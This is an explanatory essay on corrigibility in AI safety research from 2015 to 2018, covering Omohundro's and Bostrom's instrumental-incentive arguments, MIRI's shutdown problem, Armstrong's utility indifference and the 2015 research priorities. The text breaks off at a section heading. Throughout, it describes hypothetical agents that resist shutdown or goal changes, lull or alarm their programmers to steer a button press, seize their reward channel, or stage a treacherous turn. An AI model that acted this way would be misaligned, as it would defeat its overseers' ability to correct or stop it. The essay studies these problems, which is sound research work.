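# Corrigibility in the technical AI safety research agendas of 2015 to 2018

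## Why would a machine resist being switched off or corrected?

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct, modify or shut it down, without manipulating them. The technical use of the word began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI released a paper called *Corrigibility* in October 2014 and described the subject as a new problem area in the accompanying notice, *New paper* (2014). Over the next four years, those who drew up the first AI safety research programmes each had to decide how to deal with corrigibility.

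Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that programmers who find a bug in a present-day system can stop it and change it as they like. They worried that a sufficiently capable system could interfere. The reason to expect this follows from the usual way of describing a machine that pursues a goal, and doesn't depend on the machine fearing death or wanting freedom.

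### Two kinds of goal-directed machine

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. An expected-utility maximiser estimates how likely each outcome is under each possible action, weights the numbers by those likelihoods, and takes the action with the highest total. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated this in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, with the enchanted broom that fetches water for Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*. The broom's program assigns 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Suppose one trip to the well leaves the cauldron full with probability 0.95, and a second trip raises that to 0.99. Making the second trip has a higher expected utility than stopping, so the broom goes again. Soares argued that this modest-looking goal has no natural stopping point. Even at 99.9 per cent, the cauldron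 might leak, so the program will use any spare resources to raise the probability a little further.

In the simplest designs, a reinforcement learner starts without a model of the world. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward in the past. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up wanders about at first, but after many runs it heads for the space under the dining table, where it has earned the most points. It may also learn habits that nobody wanted. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a textbook case in which a robot meant to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and collects the same dirt over and over.

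### The argument from instrumental incentives

The claim that a machine would protect itself even if survival were not among its goals goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, chiefly to his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. Omohundro also gave a talk there, and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Its running example is a robot whose only goal is chess.

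A chess-playing robot ranks its actions by how much they will help it win at chess. Most of the games it could win lie in the future, and it can win them only if it is still running, so a future in which somebody has unplugged it scores very low. An action that makes unplugging less likely therefore gains value, and the robot will take it unless doing so would hurt its chess more than help it. Nobody has to program self-protection separately, because it results from the same calculation that picks good moves.

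The broom has a reason to resist even when it gains little by doing so. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent chance to Mickey halting it too early, and a 0.99 chance to filling the cauldron if nobody interferes. Leaving Mickey alone then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, while locking him out of the room first has an expected utility of 0.99. The broom would even accept a clumsy way of locking the door that spilled some water, as long as the chance of filling the cauldron stayed above 0.891. A heavy penalty for harming Mickey would change the calculation, but this utility function has no such term. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) reached the same conclusion about a chess robot. A roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it is in danger because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

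The other half of the argument is that an agent will resist a change to its goal, because it judges the change by the utility function it has now. If someone tries to make the chess robot play checkers as well, the robot foresees a future with less chess in it and resists, although the new goal includes the old one. According to Soares and colleagues, an agent that maximises some function U, and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different function U*, will still rate the switch by U, which makes it a loss. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) compares this to people, who do not come to abhor contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

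The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom put this argument in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The first two aims he listed were self-preservation and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's present final goals. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* began with the same two, according to a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people have a good reason to file a tax return, for example, but wouldn't call it a drive. The more sober term "instrumental incentive" means a reason to seek something because it helps with almost any goal.

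In his paper, Bostrom thought goal preservation more fundamental than survival for software. A program that can copy itself may lose nothing when one computer is switched off, provided that a copy with the same goals runs elsewhere. But a program given new goals may work against its old ones. Omohundro's example was a book-loving agent that an arsonist turns into a book-burner. Editing an agent's objective can therefore be worse for its current goals than switching it off, although people tend to think of the edit as the milder remedy.

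Omohundro and Bostrom both described exceptions, cases in which an agent would change its own goals. Omohundro thought that a defeated military system would accept a modified goal if the alternative was destruction. Bostrom noted that an agent might rewrite its goals so that others could trust it in a bargain, or drop a part that took too many resources to store. These exceptions offer developers little reassurance. In each case the agent changes its goal because doing so serves, or at least partly preserves, the goal it already has, and the surrender case requires somebody who can still destroy the system.

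### What the argument assumes

To resist being switched off, an agent must be able to plan by comparing futures in which it keeps running with futures in which it does not. It must also know that there is a switch and that people may use it, and have some action available that affects the switch or the people. Bostrom added that its goal must extend some way into the future. If any of these conditions is missing, the agent either has no incentive to resist or cannot act on it.

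A chess program that searches only board positions would not protect itself from being switched off, since no move in its search corresponds to guarding a power cable. This made Omohundro's argument easy to criticize. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a December blog post from Utrecht University, took him to be describing the kind of AI that already existed. He had encouraged that reading in his talk by saying that the argument covered all the systems discussed at the conference, with "sufficiently powerful" as the only qualification. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) still insisted that chess robots should be self-protective, and added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the logic.

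The claim is therefore wrong as a description of the chess programs of 2008 or 2018, but it holds as a conditional claim, which is how MIRI's "Corrigibility" had stated it. "Corrigibility" grants that a simple agent is easy to shut down at the press of a button. It says the problem begins when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. The argument does not specify when agents will be able to do this.

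A deeper assumption is that capable systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers at all. Omohundro defended it by arguing that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money and never ending up better off, and a system able to improve itself would repair such flaws. Bostrom was more cautious. An agent with a few incoherent beliefs loses little if it expects to meet no clever bookmaker to exploit them, and correcting them takes effort. The case for self-protection probably does not need such a strong assumption. Russell and colleagues argued from a weaker premise that if a system selects the actions that best allow it to complete a task, then avoiding whatever would stop it from pursuing the task is a natural subgoal. In October 2018 the mathematician Olle Häggström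 still thought the theory unsettled enough to examine it for weaknesses from four directions, in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018).

A reinforcement learner's incentive to resist comes from its reward. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, an undated grant proposal by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI, points out that the channel which delivers the reward is a physical part of the world. A capable learner might find a way to seize the channel, give itself the maximum reward from then on, and defend the channel against anyone who tried to take it back. Punishing attempts at seizure would not obviously help. Soares and Fallenstein expected that punishment would teach the agent to placate its programmers until it was strong enough to stop. A simple learner without a model of the world could not plan any of this and could only drift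 towards whatever had been rewarded in the past. How interruptions affect such a learner became a separate research question in 2016.

### What makers might want instead

"Correctable" covers several different wishes, and a system can grant one of them while refusing another.

The most basic requirement of corrigibility is that the system stops when told, but even this is less simple than it sounds. Russell and LaVictoire imagine an automated scientist that runs on many computers. It obeys the shutdown command, but the subordinate programs it created keep running the laboratories unsupervised.

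Developers also want a system that does not resist correction or use deception to avoid it. A machine that always obeyed its shutdown button could still keep its operators from pressing it by hiding whatever would alarm them, and testing the button would not reveal this. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "treacherous turn", in which the agent behaves as its programmers intended until they can no longer correct it, then returns to pursuing its own goal.

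An agent that accepts being shut down might still resist a new objective, because a shutdown only leaves it inactive, while a new objective makes it work for something that it may now rate as worthless. Good values do not guarantee corrigibility either. In another of Russell and LaVictoire's examples, a robot that has learned to care about human suffering ignores its operators' latest command and sets off for a humanitarian crisis in a distant country. Russell and LaVictoire consider this laudable in a sense, but surely not corrigible.

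The most ambitious goal is a system that helps its developers find its faults. Soares and Fallenstein counted this among the main challenges of the field, arguing that mistakes in early systems are inevitable. A machine that didn't resist correction but was merely indifferent to it might stop on command, stay honest and accept new orders, yet fail to report that its shutdown button had broken.

### Who wrote the agendas, and what for

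A research agenda is a list of open problems with an argument for working on them, and it contains few results. Newcomers can use it to find where they could start, and funders to find what they could pay for. Russell and LaVictoire took the next step in their proposal, asking for $200,000 over two years. Most of it was for a postdoctoral researcher who would start with formal models of agents that are part of their own environment, then apply them to the shutdown problem.

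Soares and Fallenstein chose topics on which people could make progress immediately, which few others were studying, which would help with safe systems in particular, and which nobody could safely hand over to a later AI. They left out program verification, though they called it absolutely crucial, because an active community was already working on it. Error tolerance, their heading for designs that stay safe and correctable even when their makers have made mistakes, met the last condition better than any other topic, because a machine with reasons to deceive its programmers would be a poor assistant for research on preventing such deception.

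The authors came from a few organizations, including MIRI. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The physicist Max Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the open letter based on the 2015 research priorities; more than 8,000 people signed it. Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, led a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Other authors worked at industrial laboratories: Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning team; OpenAI, which started in San Francisco at the end of 2015; and DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. People often collaborated across these groups. Armstrong wrote with MIRI researchers and then with DeepMind's Laurent Orseau, and Russell wrote with Tegmark and applied for funding with MIRI.

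Their documents appeared in this order:

- 18 October 2014: MIRI releases *Corrigibility*, which its authors take to a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015.
- 23 December 2014: MIRI's first agenda comes out with the post *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Its title is then *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, later *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.
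- January 2015: the research priorities of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark circulate with the open letter. *AI Magazine* prints them later that year.
- 2015 to 2017: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and others write about corrigibility on Arbital, an online encyclopedia.
- June 2016: Orseau and Armstrong present *Safely Interruptible Agents* at the conference UAI. In the same month researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Russell's group publishes *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.
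- 27 July 2016: MIRI announces its machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in *New paper* (2016).
- November 2016: Russell's group posts *The Off-Switch Game*.
- August 2017: the same group presents that paper and *Should Robots Be Obedient?* at the conference IJCAI in Melbourne.
- September 2017: Ryan Carey replies with *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.
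- November 2017: DeepMind publishes *AI Safety Gridworlds*.
- 2017 and 2018: reviews begin to sort the literature, among them the *AGI Safety Literature Review* by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter in May 2018.

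## What did MIRI's 2014 and 2015 papers ask for?

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong wrote *Corrigibility*, the ten-page paper that comes first on that timeline. They define a corrigible agent, reduce the problem to a single shutdown button, and look for a utility function that makes an agent respect the button. None of the functions they try meets all their requirements. MIRI's research agenda gives the problem a short section and refers readers to the paper for details.

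### Four criteria, and why penalties do not meet them

The informal definition of corrigibility has four parts. The agent must tolerate or assist correction, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the fault. It must preserve their ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to produce corrigible agents was reason enough to give up on a project or a whole approach.

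Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of keeping the agent's goal and adding penalties for bad conduct, such as deceiving its programmers, blocking access to the shutdown button, or building agents that have no button. An agent that maximises U, when its programmers meant it to maximise U*, gains if they believe that the two are the same, because then they will leave it alone. A penalty for deception lowers the agent's score only for whatever the programmers managed to define as deception, so its best plan is to search for some exotic way of changing their beliefs that falls outside the definition.

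Soares and colleagues considered it a mistake to build a machine that searches for ways around its penalties, even if the search fails. They compared adding penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. The argument is strongest for very capable agents, because programmers cannot list all of their options in advance. A weak agent with only a few options might have no way around a well-written penalty. Soares and colleagues also doubted that making the agent uncertain about its utility function would help, since it would still resist corrections to the rule by which it learns.

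### The shutdown problem

The four criteria are too loose to prove anything about, so Soares and colleagues studied a toy case, the shutdown problem. Shutting a system down is a crude form of correction, but they hoped to learn something about other forms by modeling it on a small scale. They did not expect anyone to fit real agents with shutdown buttons designed this way.

The model has three steps:

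1. The agent takes a first action from a finite set.
2. The programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

The agent knows how likely a press is after each possible first action, so it can plan backwards. For each first action, it works out its best second action with and without a press. It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility.

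The programmers start with two utility functions. One of them, N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want the agent to do in normal operation. They do not trust it, which is why there is a button. The other, S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine N and S into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
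2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises N.

This list of five requirements is narrower than the four informal criteria. It covers manipulation only in relation to the button and does not include repairing a broken button.

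### What should a shutdown be worth?

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose S gives one fixed score for shutting down and a lower one for anything else. An agent that had only S would make the same choices whatever the higher score was, as long as it exceeded the lower one. In the combined function, the size of the higher score matters a great deal, because the agent can compare it with the score it would get from N.

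Suppose the agent's default first action is worth 10 according to N, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent could instead lull the programmers into a false sense of security. That takes some effort, so it is worth only 9, but it lowers the chance of a press to 0.1. Or the agent could alarm them, which is also worth 9 and raises the chance to 0.9. The expected utility of each action then depends on the score for shutting down:

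| Score for shutting down | Default action | Lull the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If a shutdown is worth 0, the default action earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 and lulling the programmers earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent gives up a point of N to keep them from pressing the button. If a shutdown is worth 20, the default action earns 5 + 10 = 15 and alarming the programmers earns 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent gives up a point of N to get them to press it. If a shutdown is worth 10, the default action earns more than either kind of manipulation.

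Theorems 1 and 2 of the paper generalize these results. According to Theorem 1, if an action lowers the chance of a press but also reduces N, there is always a threshold for the shutdown score below which the agent prefers that action to the default. Theorem 2 likewise gives a threshold above which the agent prefers to cause a press. In the example, lulling the programmers loses 1 point in the half of cases where they would have left the button alone anyway, and it adds 0.4 to the chance of avoiding a press. The lower threshold is therefore 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4, or 7.75, and the upper one is 10.25.

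The range between the thresholds shrinks as the agent loses fewer points by manipulating the programmers. If lulling or alarming them lowered its score by only 0.1 points, the score for shutting down would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. A designer therefore has the least room for error with the agents that are best at manipulating people.

Soares and colleagues did not offer this pattern as a definition of manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible may innocently reassure its programmers and so lower the chance of a press. But they considered an excessive shutdown score potentially very dangerous. Because the button is there to stop a system that is doing harm, an agent that gains from a press but cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose until somebody presses it.

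Setting the score at 10, the most that the agent can get from N without a press, works only as long as the agent's prospects stay the same. Suppose it wins a lottery, so that the default action is now worth 100 and lulling the programmers is worth 99. If a shutdown is still worth 10, the agent gets 90.1 from lulling them and 55 from the default action. A heavy loss would instead make a shutdown attractive. The value of a shutdown therefore has to change with the agent's expectations.

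### Armstrong's utility indifference

Armstrong had published a method for this four years earlier. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) opens with somebody sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it has turned against humanity. A very intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it did not care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to do so. It might still turn against people, but it would probably leave the detonator working.

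Armstrong's method does not require the designers to know what utility the AI assigns to a successful rebellion. If they knew, they could give destruction the same utility, but they would simply set the utility of rebellion to zero or minus infinity instead. In Armstrong's method, the designers choose a chance event, ideally a quantum measurement, and arrange for one of its two results to set off the explosives. They then group all possible worlds by their history up to the measurement. Within each group, they adjust the utility of every explosion world by subtracting the average utility of the explosion worlds and adding the average utility of the others. If the explosion worlds average 2 and the rest average 50, every explosion world gains 48 points. The AI still prefers some explosions to others, but on average an explosion no longer lowers its utility. Armstrong proved that the probability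 of an explosion does not affect the AI's decisions up to the measurement.

The chance event is a quantum measurement so that the AI cannot predict its result. If it could, the formula would call for the average utility of worlds that the AI knew to be impossible, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong also worried about AIs that improve themselves. He expected such an AI to keep the correction when it rewrote its utility function, but could not prove this, and he warned that the AI might undermine the correction by other means.

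In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), a companion paper for the same Austin workshop, Armstrong explained why he had changed the AI's values and left its beliefs alone. He opposed making the AI believe that nobody would ever push its off button, as some had suggested, because the idea is hard to define in basic terms and planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. In his design, the button sends a signal along a wire, and a random device on the wire has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI knows that the signal will almost certainly get through, but it values that result no differently from a blocked signal, so it acts as though the signal never gets through. Armstrong conceded that such an AI has no motive to protect the button and might take it apart if it needed the raw materials.

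The companion paper also extends the method from shutdown to a change of goals. An agent that learns its values from people has a reason to interfere with that learning. Armstrong illustrated this with an agent that gives a 50 per cent chance each to cake being good and to death being good, and that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks its programmers, it will do whichever they say is good. A badly designed agent rates both results by its present, undecided values, under which one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths and get the full 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

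To remove this kind of incentive, Armstrong adjusted the agent's utility at the moment of the change. When the agent switches from goal u to goal v, its new utility is v, minus what it expects to get from v, plus what it would have expected from u without the switch. If those expectations are 8 and 50, its new utility is v + 42, so its expected utility stays at 50. The agent pursues only u before the switch and only v afterwards, and it gains nothing by blocking or hastening the switch.

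Armstrong acknowledged that this design makes the agent behave strangely. If the agent could achieve more of u by waiting, it waits even when it knows it will have switched to v by then, so it never does what it was waiting to do. It will also sacrifice anything it will later value under v for a tiny gain in u today. Armstrong called this behaviour a feature of the design, because indifference requires it, but accepted that it might be undesirable.

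### The version in *Corrigibility*

Soares and colleagues fitted a variant of this method to their three-step model. Their combined function is:

- U = N, if nobody presses the button
- U = S + f, if somebody presses it

The correction f depends on the agent's first action. It equals the N the agent expects if there is no press, minus the S it expects if there is one. Adding f after a press therefore replaces the expected S with the expected N. If the default action is worth 10 without a press and S is worth 3 after one, f is 7, and the agent expects 10 either way. Lulling or alarming the programmers is worth 9 either way, so the agent chooses the default action, and the chance of a press doesn't affect its choice.

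Theorem 3 covers the moment after a press. The agent has already taken its first action, so f is a constant and cannot affect the choice of a second action. The agent therefore does what is best under S, which is to shut down. Theorem 4 generalizes the comparison between 10 and 9. The agent ranks its possible first actions only by how much N it expects from them if nobody presses the button, and will not give up any amount of N, however small, to change the chance of a press.

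This appears to meet the first three requirements. But it also implies (Theorem 5) that the agent chooses its first action exactly as an N-maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would press the button. Armstrong avoided giving the AI a false belief, but it still behaves as if it had one. This behaviour causes both of the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

### No incentive to keep the button working

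The first failure concerns what the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project by writing the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. Suppose adding this feature takes a little time, so the project is worth 9.99 with it and 10 without it. Suppose also that S gives 0 if the machines halt after a press and −1,000 if they keep running. With the feature, the agent expects 9.99 whether or not there is a press. Without it, f rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 after a press, the same as without one, and it leaves the feature out.

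By Theorem 6, the agent makes the same choice no matter how small the saving or how great the harm according to S. It fails the fourth requirement completely, because the same rule leads it to remove its own shutdown routine if its code would run slightly better without it, and to build successors without one if that is any easier.

The minus sign in front of S causes the problem, because it compensates the agent for any damage the agent does to its prospects under S. The *Utility indifference* page of Arbital, an online encyclopedia, credits this objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and draws from it the general rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The page also explains that the agent cannot simply ignore future changes in f, because it would then disapprove of its own later decisions, which would use a different value of f.

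Soares and colleagues traced the trouble to their own list of requirements. Under a strict reading of the fifth, the agent must behave as a pure N-maximiser until somebody presses the button, which would mean devoting no resources to preserving its ability to shut down. The fourth requires it to devote some, but they could not say how much. Requiring the agent to preserve this ability "at all costs" would be a bad answer, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

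The two workshop papers differ on whether Armstrong's own version has this flaw. Soares and colleagues wrote that it does not, although it still leads the agent to take bad gambles. Armstrong was less sure, and listed the same worries in a footnote, that the agent might not preserve the machinery for changing its values or might build subagents without it. In the main text, he thought a small tweak might resolve them.

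### Odd beliefs about the button

In the second, stranger failure, the agent acts as if it could prevent an outcome by committing to press its own shutdown button when that outcome occurs. Suppose that N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent rates each action by the N it expects when there is no press, and with the arm in place there is no press only when the coin lands heads. It therefore rates building the arm at 10, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

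This breaks the third requirement. The agent would also break the second by dismantling an arm that pressed the button after heads. Soares and colleagues thought the same incentives could be disastrous in more complex settings. An agent might take wild gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed in all but the best outcome. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever an outcome was worse than it expected, so that the programmers would press the button. If the programmers tended to shut it down just when things were going well by its own standards, it would have an incentive to change the programmers.

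Soares and colleagues compared this to the familiar complaint that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news". The theory rates an action by what it indicates about the world, including things the action does not cause. Soares and colleagues hoped a better account of what would happen if the agent acted differently might fix this second failure, and thought the first was harder to fix.

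Later attempts did not solve the problem. The Arbital page considers giving N and S fixed weights, such as three quarters and one quarter, whatever the real chance of a press. Facing an asteroid that is 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth, such an agent would take control of the button and commit to pressing it only if the asteroid hits, because it calculates that this cuts the risk to about 25 per cent. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed that the calculation treat the button as independent of its causes, so that the agent would gain nothing by making the press depend on the asteroid. According to the page, that agent would probably go wrong in another way, by giving the actual world a very low probability.

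Armstrong later changed what the agent receives compensation for. In the formula in *Indifference utility functions*, the agent compares a press that changes its goal with a press that fails to change it. The agent no longer acts as if a press could not happen, and the mechanical arm is no longer useful, because a press after tails now counts as tails. But the agent's behaviour depends on an unlikely world in which people press the button and nothing happens. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* explains that people in that world would be panicking, trying again, or trying to shut the AI down by other means, which makes it a poor guide to normal operation.

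Even with a perfect way of combining N and S, the programmers would still have to write S. An agent on a single computer could save its state to disk and switch off the power, but an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped controlling its machinery immediately. If it had to take down everything it had built, parts of it would need to keep running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues left this open and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they did not know what would replace it.

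MIRI took the shutdown problem to outside mathematicians without success. According to *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody came up with a really good idea at workshops whose participants included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. The MIRI researchers who wrote the supplement now think "preference-learning problem" would have been a better name, because they had wanted to know how an agent could let one more yes-or-no answer from people change its preferences without tampering with the answer.

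The five requirements are still a common starting point. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper of January 2026, labels them S1 to S5 and proves that an agent with five separately ranked objectives can satisfy them in a version of the off-switch game. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024, in the 2025 volume of *Philosophical Studies*) proves three theorems about why most of them are hard to meet together. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) checks a new method against the same list and finds that it meets four of the requirements directly and the one about new agents with an extension.

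### The place of shutdown in MIRI's agenda

MIRI's first agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), covered much more than the shutdown problem. It set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers improve it. Soares and Fallenstein divided these into six topics, and MIRI published a supporting paper for each, with *Corrigibility* listed first.

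Four of the six topics belong to the first challenge, under the heading of highly reliable agent designs:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world that it is itself part of, and how it can find the object of its goal, such as diamond, in a model of that world whose physics may turn out to be wrong.
- Decision theory: how to work out what would happen if an agent did something that, as a deterministic program, it is not going to do.
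- Logical uncertainty: how to reason about consequences that one has not had time to calculate. Someone may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know where the ball will come out.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can come to trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it cannot predict in detail. The name refers to the writer Vernor Vinge.

The fifth topic is error-tolerant agent designs, where corrigibility appears, and the sixth is value learning. The section on reliable designs runs to about six pages, while the one on error tolerance is little more than one page long. Soares and Fallenstein explained that reliability raised the most questions that people could already work on. The topics also overlap. An agent that builds an arm to press its own button has a fault in its decision theory, and an agent that must build only corrigible successors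 needs a way to reason about successors smarter than itself.

The page on error tolerance lists three technical problems. The first, corrigibility, is to find what sort of reasoning can reflect the fact that an agent is incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways. This problem is much broader than the shutdown button. The second, utility indifference, is to find a utility function under which an agent switches its preferences on demand and has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. Soares and Fallenstein described Armstrong's technique as a partial but not fully satisfactory solution.

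The third problem, domesticity, is how to give an agent a safe incentive to have little effect on the world. A rule against affecting the physical world cannot work, because the agent's own memory chips are physical. Restricting the agent to its own hardware also seems insufficient. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary search program set to design an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. An agent that avoided large effects would also have to account for its programmers, who react to what it does and influence the world in chaotic ways.

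Corrigibility most clearly passed one of the agenda's four tests for choosing topics, which was whether the work could not safely be left to a later AI. Soares and Fallenstein contrasted it with computer vision, which an intelligent agent with poor eyesight would have its own reasons to improve. Corrigibility had a weaker case on the test of tractability. The shutdown problem was concrete enough to start on, but the first serious attempts had already failed, and Soares and Fallenstein admitted in the revised agenda that it was less clear whether the agenda's problems could be fully solved.

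Soares and Fallenstein also answered the complaint that much of the agenda sounded like general AI theory, using chess as a comparison. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible games. No computer can do that, but a designer who understands the ideal can judge whether a shortcut comes close to it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted ideals of this kind for safe agents. They had none for corrigibility, because the five requirements conflicted with each other. *Corrigibility* ends by predicting that the eventual theory will probably look nothing like a mixture of two utility functions.

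The revised agenda, *Agent Foundations*, keeps the three problems of error tolerance word for word but gives corrigibility less prominence elsewhere. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein used corrigibility research as their example of work that nobody could delegate to a machine. In the revision, they used error-tolerant design instead. They also cut a passage near the end in which they had asked readers to imagine the chagrin if people urgently needed a mature theory of corrigibility in a few decades and the field had not advanced since 2014.

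## How did the 2015 research priorities treat human control?

MIRI published its agenda on 23 December 2014. By late January 2015, the word "corrigible" had reached a much larger audience through *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which was attached to an open letter on AI. The paper has one paragraph on corrigibility, in a section on long-term control. A separate section on short-term control covers cars and weapons but not machines that might resist control.

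### The letter and its attachment

The letter followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. In its notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported that the signatories included just over 70 researchers on 11 January. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter, and the number later passed 8,000.

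The open letter that accompanied the research priorities is short and general. It recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", refers readers to the attached priorities for examples, and does not mention shutdown or correction. In their *AI Magazine* article, Russell and colleagues described the signatures as support for the priorities themselves, but someone could easily have signed the letter without an opinion on corrigibility, or without having heard of it. The signatories included Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and all four researchers who wrote *Corrigibility*.

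Russell and colleagues credited the conference's attendees with input to the document, but the drafting seems to have started earlier. The January version's reference list includes a website visited on 27 November 2014, five weeks before the conference in Puerto Rico. János Kramár and Richard Mallah made major contributions to the first draft. Commenters included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the autonomous weapons researcher Heather Roff, and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. None of the people thanked by name wrote *Corrigibility*.

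### Four headings

Russell and colleagues sorted computer science research on robust AI by the ways in which a system can go wrong:

- Verification: how to prove that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security: how to stop unauthorized people from manipulating the system.
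- Control: how to give people meaningful control over a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

The last heading is needed because some systems will pass every test under the first two and still need correcting. A verification theorem proves that if the environment satisfies some assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies some requirements. The assumptions may be false, and the requirements may be wrong, as with the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again. Nobody can prove that the requirements are right, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check them against.

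The question about fixing the system is narrower than the definition of control that comes before it. A driver who takes over from an automated car controls the car but has not repaired the software that made the mistake. The short-term section is about people taking over from an automated system, and repair comes up only in the long-term section.

### Cars and weapons in the short term

Russell and colleagues thought it might be desirable to keep a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" for some safety-critical systems, "especially vehicles and weapons platforms". In the usual sense of these terms, a human in the loop must approve what the machine does, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. They recommended research on how a car and its driver should hand control to each other, and called automated vehicles a test-bed for such techniques. They also recommended research on dividing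 tasks between people and computers so that people use their judgement on the decisions where it is most valuable.

These are problems of timing, attention and the division of labour. The machine has no reason to hold on to control, so a good protocol would be enough to solve them. Russell and colleagues also used the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it, although their section on law and ethics had listed its definition for weapons as an open question.

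### Corrigible systems in the long term

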